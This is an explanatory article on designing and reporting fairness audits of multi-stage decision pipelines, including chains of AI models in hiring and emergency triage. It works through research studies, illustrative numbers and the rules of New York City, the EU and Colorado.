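Colorado has no binding list of the rating variables an insurer may control for. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to have procedures for finding and correcting racial discrimination, but leaves the required statistical tests to the Division. The testing rules it drafted for life insurers in 2023 relied on estimating race from names and addresses. When location also affects the premium, errors in the race estimate are related to the outcome under test.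 For example, a white customer in a mostly Black neighbourhood is more likely to be counted as Black and also pays the local price.

The Colorado Division of Insurance has not adopted the draft. Its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* responded to life insurers who asked how to describe tests in their December 2024 reports when no testing rules existed. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that a later version excuses life, car and health insurers from describing such tests until the Division adopts rules for their line of business. They must still comply with the rest of the governance regulation.

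## What changes when the pipeline is made of several AI models?

The lenders and insurers discussed so far mostly pass a score or tier to a person or a fixed rule. In newer systems, the next stage is often another model. A recruiting system might use one model to score how well each résumé matches a job, a second to summarise the applicant in light of that score, and a third to decide whom to interview. The second model takes the match score as an ordinary input, like years of experience.

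Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply, all equally qualified. The first model gives a high score to any résumé that repeats phrases from the job advertisement, as 70% of résumés in group A and 50% in group B do. The second model writes a favourable summary for 90% of applicants with a high score and 30% of the rest. The third invites 80% of applicants with a favourable summary and 30% of the rest.

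| Stage | Input | Group A | Group B | Gap among people with the same input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High match score | Résumé wording | 70% | 50% | 0 |
| Favourable summary | Match score | 72% | 60% | 0 |
| Interview | Summary | 66% | 60% | 0 |

If three vendors supplied the models, each could truthfully report that its product treats identical inputs identically. The 6-point gap between equally qualified people comes from the first model's preference for certain phrases, and no test of the other two would find it. The gap equals the 20-point gap in scores multiplied by the effect that each later model's input has on its output (0.20 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06). In this chain, the later models shrink the gap because their outputs depend only partly on their inputs.

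### Fair parts and unfair wholes

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that components can each be fair alone and still form an unfair system. Their main standard is individual fairness, under which two people's chances of a good outcome may differ by no more than the people themselves differ in ways relevant to the task:

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Here p(u) is person u's chance, and D measures how different u and v are for the task in question.

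In one of their examples, a job advertiser and a grocery advertiser compete for a single slot on a web page. Suppose two people are equally qualified for the job, and the job advertiser bids for each with probability 0.8. The grocery advertiser bids for the first person with probability 0.6 and for the second with probability 0.2, because the first buys more groceries, and it wins whenever both advertisers bid. The first person therefore sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The second person is twice as likely to see it, even though the two are equally qualified and each advertiser meets its own standard.

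By the theorem, such a pair of classifiers exists for any two tasks with nontrivial measures of similarity, whatever the tie-breaking rule. It doesn't follow that every combination of fair classifiers is unfair.

Group admission rates that are equal at each college can also become unequal when the colleges' decisions are combined. Suppose a college admits strong applicants with probability 1, middling ones with probability 0.75 and weak ones with probability 0.5. Half of group A is strong and half is weak, while everyone in group B is middling, so the college admits 75% of each group. If everyone also applies to a second college with the same policy, 87.5% of group A and 93.75% of group B get at least one offer. Dwork and Ilvento regard this failure as something of a technicality, because the second application brings individuals' chances closer together.

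The auditor therefore has to decide which outcome matters. For a student who can't pay the fees, that outcome is admission with enough financial aid, and having fair admissions and aid offices doesn't guarantee a fair chance of getting both. Unfair stages can also combine into a fair system, as when managers add back the points that a biased grade took away. Testing each stage separately therefore can't show whether the whole system is fair.

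### What a cutoff does to a small gap

Many stages pass on a yes or no instead of a score, which can turn a small disparity into a large one. In an example from *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024), a company's recruiters hired 49% of women and 51% of men. A model that knows only each applicant's sex gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man a score of 0.51. If the company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women.

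They call the change that the cutoff makes to a person's score the margin complement:

M = 1(S ≥ t) − S

S is the score, t is the cutoff, and 1(S ≥ t) equals 1 for people whose score reaches the cutoff and 0 for everyone else. M is +0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman. The scores therefore account for 2 points of the 100-point gap, and the cutoff accounts for the other 98. An auditor of the next stage who held the yes or no constant could not compare men with women, because every "yes" is a man and every "no" is a woman.

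Real models have more to go on than sex, but a cutoff can still enlarge a gap. Suppose a qualification W is spread evenly between 0 and 1 among women and between 0.1 and 1.1 among men, and the score is 0.1 + 0.5W, plus 0.05 for men. Men's scores are 10 points higher on average, 5 directly and 5 through the qualification. A cutoff of 0.5 accepts 40% of men and 20% of women, which doubles both parts. (A similar example in the paper describes W as having a PhD or not, but the formula given for the gap fits a continuous measure like this one.)

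A cutoff can also remove a gap. If one group scored 0.6 and the other 0.9, a cutoff of 0.5 would accept everyone.

Plečko and Bareinboim use this to split business necessity, the legal defence described earlier, into two versions. The weak version allows a permitted path to carry only the disparity already present in the real outcome, while the strong version also allows whatever disparity the cutoff adds. If the qualification is a legitimate reason to prefer some applicants, the weak version excuses 5 of the 10 points of disparity that run through the qualification after the cutoff. This distinction seems useful because a company can show that a qualification matters without showing that it needs such a sharp cutoff. The split depends on their causal model, which assumes no hidden common causes of the kind that were a problem for the earlier decompositions.

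### Summaries that pass a group comparison

A text summary can carry more information than a score or a yes-or-no flag. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four language models write nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés, changing only the applicant's name. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. Almost none contained the applicant's first name, and none contained a surname or a gendered pronoun.

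Two models then rated applicants from 1 to 10. Some racial and gender groups consistently scored higher than others when the models rated the résumés directly. Those differences vanished or became negligible when the models saw only the fourth sentence, but individual ratings depended more on the name. At a cutoff of 6, changing the name on a résumé reversed the decision in 8.8% of comparisons with one model and 10.2% with the other, up from 5.6% and 2.9% for the full résumés. An auditor comparing only group averages would have approved the stage with the less stable decisions.

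Much of this instability probably has little to do with race. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name changed the fourth sentence's tone a lot, rerunning the model with the same name also changed the tone a lot. The experiment also exaggerates the problem by showing the judge only one sentence. When shown all four sentences, each judge reversed its decision in 4.4% of comparisons, which was lower than with the full résumé for one judge and higher for the other.

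### Emergency triage by a team of models

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, followed a racial gap through a whole team of models. They took 120 real emergency-department cases from a US hospital database and wrote versions that were identical except for a demographic word, such as "a 47-year-old Black male" and "a 47-year-old White male". Five copies of one model then handled each version:

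1. Each copy gave a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, along with decisions about tests, imaging, admission, pain relief and mental-health referral.
2. In two rounds of discussion, each copy saw some of the others' answers and revised its own.
3. A final call to the model received the case and the five latest answers, and made the team's decision.

The study tested five models (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama) and four team structures. The copies in a team either all received one another's answers, received only their neighbours' answers in a ring, received only the previous copy's answer in a chain, or communicated through a central copy.

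Before any discussion, changing "White" to "Black" changed the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings, depending on the model. Some of these flips must be random, because the models' answers vary from run to run, but random flips would go both ways equally often. Llama rated the Black version more urgent in 99 flips and the White version more urgent in 11. Qwen3's flips split 80 to 25, which was the least lopsided result apart from Phi-4's.

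The gap did not reverse in the teams. Wang and colleagues ran each of the 20 combinations of model and structure three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the team's final decisions gave the Black versions more urgent care on average, and in the other three there was no gap.

The gap is small. When every copy of Qwen3 saw all the others, the final level was more urgent for the Black version in 23 of 360 pairs and for the White version in 6, an average difference of 0.047 levels. The 57 out of 60 result is also weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds, because all the runs used the same 120 cases.

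More urgent care can still do harm if race determines who gets it. It takes staff and beds from other patients, and unnecessary tests and admissions carry risks. An accuracy audit would have missed the difference, because the average error was nearly the same for both versions where the hospital's own triage levels were available for comparison.

The direction may differ for other kinds of model. For a conventional risk model built on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, Plečko and Bareinboim estimated that the direct effect of race made Black patients less likely to receive acute care.

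### Why hiding race from the last step failed

Wang and colleagues tried three repairs. They told the final step to ignore demographics, removed every race word from its input, or warned every copy and the final step about stereotypes. Averaging their results over the 20 combinations gives:

| Stage or repair | Average gap, triage levels | Range across combinations |
|---|---|---|
| First answers, before discussion | 0.044 | 0.014 to 0.086 |
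| Final decision, no repair | 0.044 | 0.019 to 0.069 |
| Final decision, fairness instruction | 0.045 | 0.014 to 0.072 |
| Final decision, race words removed | 0.044 | 0.014 to 0.072 |
| Final decision, warning about stereotypes | 0.071 | 0.044 to 0.092 |

Removing race words from the final step had no effect on average because race had already affected the triage levels that the five copies passed on. In one case, a man with a history of cardiac arrest had a fever two days after a procedure. All five copies gave the White version level 3, while three of the five gave the Black version level 2. After one round of discussion, the other two also moved to level 2. The final step then received five identical answers for each version and repeated that answer. Neither record looks wrong on its own, which is what the title's "laundering" refers to.

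The test by Wang and colleagues implies that an audit holding the five triage levels constant would make the last step look neutral, although the team as a whole treats the two versions differently. They did not run such an audit. When race words are removed, the final step gets the same case text for both versions, so only the copies' answers can differ. If those answers are also the same, the final decisions can differ only by chance. This inference is exact for the teams with race words removed but approximate for the original teams, because removing the words moved the gap by up to about 0.02 levels in individual combinations.

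The averages also cast doubt on the study's claim that every model has some team structure that amplifies its bias. The first answers come before any discussion, so the structure can't affect them. Yet Mistral's gap in those answers ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four structures. With this much random variation, the study can't reliably show which structures amplify the gap, and on average discussion left it unchanged.

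### What reduced the gap

Wang and colleagues favour a repair that gives each of the five copies a different version of the same patient: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or unlabelled. When every copy saw all the others' answers, the final gap between the copies given the Black and White versions was 67% to 94% smaller than the original team's gap. In the chain, it was larger than the original team's gap for three of the five models.

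These percentages measure disagreement inside the team, not a racial gap in final decisions. The mixed team makes only one decision per patient, and it receives the same five versions whatever the patient's race, so the label can change the decision only by chance.

Removing race from every copy's input achieves the same thing more simply, with almost no change in accuracy. It might not work as well on real medical notes, where a patient's name, language or neighbourhood can also indicate race. The experiment changed one explicit word, so it didn't test how well either repair handles those clues.

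The study's detection method may be more useful than its repairs. In a cross-version audit, the auditor runs the entire system once for each version of a case and compares the final decisions, without holding any intermediate output constant. This captures the label's effect through every stage. It misses anything that happened before the case reached the system, such as a doctor recording a Black patient's symptoms less fully. It also shares the weakness of the name swaps that PopResume tried to improve on.

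Even a comparison of final decisions can miss shifts that occur during discussion. In a separate test for differences by patients' sex with Qwen3, final decisions showed no gap between men and women. But when copies of the model discussed cases through a central copy, imaging recommendations shifted towards men in all ten cases where the gap changed. This result is only exploratory, because the researchers selected those ten cases after seeing that the gap had changed.

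### Hiring assessments, one job at a time

Holding a variable constant can also reveal a gap. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained about 4.2 million job applications that the assessment company pymetrics had scored between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games, and a model compares their play with that of at least 50 current employees in the role. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a recommendation, and employers probably reject most applicants who score lower.

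The study applied the US four-fifths rule, which flags a group if its selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The study also required the difference to be statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all jobs pooled (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate, pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Share of positions that fail the test | 10.6% | 5.3% |
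| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |

The pooled data pass easily, but more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions that fail. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. If the tool recommends 60% of Black and 40% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and 40% of Black and 60% of white applicants for finance jobs, both groups have a pooled rate of 50% when each applies equally often to both kinds of job.

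Comparing applicants within a position makes sense because they choose the position before the model scores them, and each position is a separate competition. Comparing applicants with the same score would be useless, as it was for the health-cost software, because the same cutoff applies to everyone, so people with the same score get the same decision.

Controlling for position isn't always safe, though. If an employer steered Black applicants towards positions with stricter models, comparing applicants within each position would hide the steering, much as controlling for department could at Berkeley.

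An earlier outside audit, the *pymetrics audit result whitepaper*, confirmed from the source code that pymetrics tested its models as it claimed, and that the process produced models that met the four-fifths rule for gender and race. The later study examined outcomes for real applicants. The two results may differ because a model that passes on test data can still fail with the people who apply for a particular job.

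Testing each position separately doesn't show how applicants fare across employers. pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor session can affect many applications. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, more than if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 under independent decisions.

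The study doesn't measure how well applicants would have done the jobs or compare the models with human screeners on the same applicants. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups it analysed. The evidence that many positions fail the four-fifths rule is strong, but it doesn't support Stanford HAI's broader statement that these tools increase racial bias.

### When a model codes the control

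Auditors can add a model of their own to the pipeline. An auditor with thousands of résumés might use a language model to rate each applicant's experience, then control for the rating. This rating can cause the same trouble as a variable that the audited organisation produced.

Let Q be the true qualification, G = 1 for members of one group, and Y = aG + bQ the outcome. If the auditor's model codes the qualification as Q̂ = Q + δG, then:

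Y = (a − bδ)G + bQ̂

The audit reports a − bδ instead of a. If the employer docks the group 3 points (a = −3), a unit of qualification is worth 10 points (b = 10), and the auditor's model rates the group 0.3 units too low (δ = −0.3), the adjusted gap is −3 − 10(−0.3) = 0.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) provides some evidence that such errors occur. It found that implicit signs of a writer's race or ethnicity systematically affected how language models labelled text. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a similar error in outcomes. A model can be accurate on average and still distort the estimated gap between groups. If it rates one group δ/2 too high and the other δ/2 too low, its errors average zero, but the estimated gap shifts by δ.

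The size of the error can also depend on which model the auditor picks. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that choosing a model to label data also means choosing that model's pattern of errors, so two researchers with the same data could reach different estimates. Neither this paper nor the previous one measures what happens when an auditor uses the labels as controls, so we still don't know how often this distorts real fairness audits.

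The closest work on controls uses job histories instead of text. In *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*, Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024) adapted a model trained on 24 million résumés to compress each worker's career into a short list of numbers. They then compared the wages of men and women with similar careers.

A model tuned only to predict wages can discard details that add little to its accuracy but differ greatly between men and women, such as the timing of a career break. Leaving these out biases the adjusted wage gap. Vafa and colleagues got better estimates in simulations with a known true gap when they tuned the model to preserve information about both wages and gender, or to capture the wage difference directly.

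In US survey data, full career histories explained more of the gender wage gap than the usual summaries of experience and occupation. But past discrimination can shape those careers, as it can the experience data in PopResume, so adjusting for a more detailed history can also remove more of the effects of that discrimination from the gap.

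## How should an audit of a decision pipeline be designed and reported?

Suppose a company hires analysts in three steps. A vendor's model compares each résumé with the job description and gives it a high or low match score. A recruiter reads the résumé and the score, then rates the applicant high or low. A manager then interviews applicants and decides who gets an offer. The company asks an auditor whether this process is fair to group B.

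The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the question and the boundary of the system. Here the question is whether people with equal experience when they apply have equal chances of an offer, so the system includes the model, the recruiters and the managers. The question comes first because the same regression can answer one question and mislead on another. The auditor should also record who chose what the model predicts. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, warn that an audit that begins after an institution has set the objective may certify an unequal policy.
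2. Draw the pipeline, and mark who set each variable and who saw it. A variable's name can mislead. Applicants state their own years of experience on a form, but "relevant experience" is a system-produced variable if the vendor's model extracts it from the résumé.
3. Choose the controls and cutoffs before seeing any results, and file the plan with someone outside the company. Anyone who chooses afterwards can stop at the regression they like best.
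4. Report the gap with nothing held constant, then with only the variables fixed before the system acted, then with each later variable added in the order the system produced it. Readers can see which control shrinks the gap and ask who produced it.
5. Audit each system-produced variable as an outcome. If a gap disappears once the rating enters the regression, the cause may lie in the rating.
6. Where possible, run the same cases through the whole pipeline with only the sign of group membership changed, as in the cross-version audit of the triage models. This works even if the auditor has no record of everything that decision-makers saw.
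7. Give a range for whatever the auditor can't measure, and state the assumption behind each end of it.

### What each result permits

All the numbers for this company are made up. Each group has 1,000 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have at least three years' experience | 60% | 40% |
| High match score, experienced applicants | 80% | 70% |
| High match score, other applicants | 30% | 20% |
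| High rating, after a high match score | 80% | 70% |
| High rating, after a low match score | 30% | 20% |
| Offer, after a high rating | 60% | 60% |
| Offer, after a low rating | 10% | 10% |
| Offer, all applicants | 40% | 30% |

The fourth step gives these results:

| Held constant (made-up data) | Gap in offers | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 points | Group A gets offers more often, for whatever reason |
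| Experience | 7.5 points | Equally experienced applicants have unequal chances in the process as a whole |
| Experience and match score | 5 points | Something after the match score adds to the gap |
| Experience, match score and rating | 0 | Managers make offers at equal rates to applicants with the same rating |

The second line is fair grounds for blaming the company only if equally experienced applicants are also alike in other relevant ways. The last two lines correctly show where the problem is only if recruiters and managers don't act on relevant information that the auditor lacks.

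In the fifth step, the auditor examines the score and the rating as outcomes. At equal experience, applicants in group B are 10 percentage points less likely to get a high match score. At an equal match score, they are 10 points less likely to get a high rating. A high score raises the chance of a high rating by 50 points, and a high rating raises the chance of an offer by 50 points. The model therefore accounts for 2.5 points of the gap in offers (0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5) and the recruiters for 5 (0.10 × 0.5). The groups' difference in experience accounts for the other 2.5. As in the promotion example, the order of calculation doesn't matter.

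Next, the auditor sends the model and the recruiters identical résumés under names typical of each group. Suppose the match scores don't change, but the recruiters give high ratings to résumés with group B names less often, by 10 percentage points. This confirms that recruiters react to the name or to what they infer from it. The model evidently responds to something else that differs between the groups' real résumés, such as their wording. This test can't cover offers, because invented applicants can't attend an interview.

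An audit that changes only the names on otherwise identical résumés can also miss part of the problem, and it would have found none in this company's model. *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that a well-known experiment with names on résumés held even the applicants' neighbourhoods constant, so it probably understated how much irrelevant characteristics affect callbacks.

It is unclear whether the model's 10-point difference is unfair, because the résumés might show a skill that the auditor has no data on. If that skill raised the chance of a high score by 40 points and were 25 points more common in group A at equal experience, it would explain the whole difference. If the auditor can justify assuming that the skill is between 0 and 25 points more common in group A, the model's unfair contribution is between 0 and 2.5 points, and the audit should report a total of 5 to 7.5 points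 for the process.

### Why the company should not choose the controls

The company could publish only the last line of the results and report a gap of zero, without changing any decisions or stating anything false. Because it built the process, it also knows in advance which variables will remove the gap. The Harvard and Oracle disputes show how much can depend on the choice of variables, even when both sides have experts.

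Common advice on pay audits lets the employer choose the controls. In a guide for other employers, Google recommends controlling for whatever the company's "compensation philosophy" says should affect pay, such as job level and performance. If two controls are closely related, such as level and tenure, it suggests keeping the more important one. An employer that kept level would drop tenure, which it had less influence over.

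An example in the California Commission on the Status of Women and Girls' *Measuring Pay Equity* uses a formula that predicts each employee's pay as $30,000, plus $2,000 for each year of tenure, plus $10,000 for each point of performance. For a woman with five years' tenure whose work deserves a 3, the formula predicts $70,000. If her manager gives her a 2 instead, it predicts $60,000, and if she earns that amount, the analysis will show her as correctly paid.

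The company should still be able to propose controls and explain them before anyone sees the results, since it knows which qualifications the job requires. The auditor should decide which controls answer the stated question and publish every row of the table.

### Testing a rating for taint

Analysts commonly test whether a rating is a fair control by regressing it on group membership and on variables from earlier in the process. If the coefficient on group is close to zero, they treat the rating as untainted. This check detects the recruiters' 10-point difference at the invented company, but it can easily fail in other cases.

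If the recruiters had followed only the match score, giving high ratings to 80% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers in both groups, the check would show no difference between the groups with the score held constant. But applicants in group B would still get high ratings 5 percentage points less often than equally experienced applicants in group A, because the ratings would reproduce the model's error. The auditor should therefore run the check first with only the variables fixed before the system acted, then add the score and run it again.

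Merit that the match score leaves out can also offset real bias, as in the grading model. If the score understates group B's merit, recruiters might reward the strengths it left out and also mark the group down unfairly, leaving no visible difference between the groups.

A small sample can also make a biased rating look unbiased. If each group has 100 people and about half are rated high, a 10-percentage-point difference between the groups is only about 1.4 standard errors, too small to be statistically significant. With 1,000 people in each group, the same difference is about 4.5 standard errors. An auditor who finds no significant difference should report how large a difference the audit could have missed.

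The check can also flag a fair rating. Suppose the job requires a certificate that the auditor has no record of. Among applicants with the same experience and score, 60% of group A and 40% of group B have the certificate, and having it raises the chance of a high rating by 50 percentage points. Group A's rate of high ratings will then be 10 percentage points higher than group B's, even if recruiters ignore group membership.

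Google's guide instead suggests running the pay analysis with and without performance ratings to look for bias in the ratings. The court in *Morgan* rejected the same reasoning about past pay, because dropping a fair control can also change the pay gap.

A measure of qualification from outside the process would help more than either test. For example, the company could give a work-sample test to a random selection of applicants, including ones it would otherwise reject, and have someone mark it without seeing names or scores. The auditor could then compare the ratings of applicants who did equally well on the test. Risk adjustment can use the same results, but it can't replace them if all the predictors come from the company. Without such a measure, the taint check is a reason to investigate further, and whatever it finds, the audit should report the gap with and without the rating.

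### What an outside auditor needs

An outside auditor of this pipeline would need:

- records of everyone who applied, including people who withdrew and people the model screened out
- the inputs and outputs of each stage as they stood at the time, and what each recruiter and manager could see
- the model's version history, the cutoffs and every case in which someone overrode a score
- group membership, with a note of whether applicants stated it or someone inferred it
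- permission to run test cases through the model and, if possible, past the recruiters
- a measure of qualification that neither the company nor its vendor produced

The first item matters because an auditor who uses a file of interviewed applicants is already conditioning on the score and rating. The second lets the auditor distinguish what a recruiter knew from what somebody added to the file later.

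Companies often don't have the records an audit needs. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports on research that found many employers don't track applicants' race and gender. A vendor may hold the model's version history and refuse to share it. For public bodies, Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend purchase contracts that guarantee access to documentation, change logs, incident reports and independent testing. A private company could ask for the same terms before it buys a model, when it has the most bargaining power.

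EU law can make group data harder to access. Article 4a of the AI Act lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, to detect bias if other data won't do. Sex and age don't count as sensitive data here. No "other parties" may receive or access the sensitive data, and the provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It's unclear whether an auditor hired by the provider counts as another party. The provider could instead run the auditor's code and share only group totals, but then the auditor couldn't check the underlying records.

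### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated tools for hiring and promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. For a tool that selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, called the scoring rate. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

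The formula has no control variables, so an employer can't make a gap disappear by adjusting for its own ratings. For the invented company, the match score would have an impact ratio of 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. This ratio includes the difference in experience and contains no information about the recruiters. The rule doesn't set a minimum ratio.

System-produced variables can still affect an audit by determining who is in its sample. Suppose a second tool scores only applicants with high match scores, and half of those it scores in each group are above the median. Its impact ratio is 1.00, although 30% of all applicants in group A reached the second tool, compared with 20% in group B. The rule covers tools that screen people early in the process, but it doesn't require an audit of the whole process.

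The median can also be the wrong cutoff. If half of each group scores above it, the impact ratio is 1.00, even when the employer interviews only the top tenth and that tenth includes 16% of group A and 4% of group B.

The rule also requires the audit to state how many people it left out because their sex or race was unknown, but not how much including them could change the results. In the rule's own example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 people were of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white selection rate could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected. Those extremes are implausible, but an audit could easily report them beside the 0.84.

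The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, carries more weight than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions, so many tools are not covered. If the invented company says its recruiters' own reading of the résumé counts at least as much as the match score, it needs no audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered.

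DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to Hoodline (2026), the city received two complaints during the review period, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential violations among the companies examined. The enforcing agency has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated employment tools. Stronger enforcement would produce more audits but would not change the formula they use.

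### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats hiring tools as high-risk and will require their providers to look for, prevent and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. This requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a July amendment moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

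The act doesn't prescribe a rate, a comparison or a list of controls. It comes closest to addressing system-produced variables in Article 4a, which refers to biases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The act as adopted in 2024 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of such feedback loops. For example, a match score can influence whom a company hires and so shape the data that trains the next model.

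Those provisions cover what enters an AI system, not which variables an auditor holds constant. The text does not clearly forbid a provider from checking its match score only among applicants with the same recruiter rating. The technical standards could address this by requiring providers to report who produced each control variable. Article 4a also lets companies that only use an AI system process sensitive data to look for bias, but this permission creates no obligation to do so.

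### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* describes a shift from risk management and impact assessments towards disclosure and consumer rights. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. Its detailed rules were still in draft at a public hearing on October 26. There, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least another year on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce.

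The new law covers more tools than New York's because it applies whenever a tool's output is more than a minimal factor in the decision. Companies must tell people that they use such a tool and, after an unfavourable decision, explain its role. They don't have to compare groups, so the law has no rules on which variables to control for.

The law treats system-produced variables differently from other data, in a way that protects the system. A rejected applicant can ask the invented company to correct a wrong number of years' experience, but the company needn't correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", which would seem to include both the match score and the recruiter's rating. The applicant can also ask for a human review where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. A review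 could in effect correct one applicant's score, but a reviewer looking at one file is unlikely to notice a 10-point difference between groups.

State anti-discrimination law still applies, and the audit procedure could be useful in court. If a decision influenced by such a tool leads to a discrimination claim, the law divides responsibility between the tool's developer and the company using it according to their relative fault. For the invented company, a court might have to separate the 2.5 points that came from the vendor's model from the 5 that came from the recruiters. To do that, it would need every applicant's match score, rating and group membership. For three years, companies must keep records that show compliance. The law gives version numbers and change logs as examples, but it doesn't expressly require companies to keep match scores, ratings or group membership.
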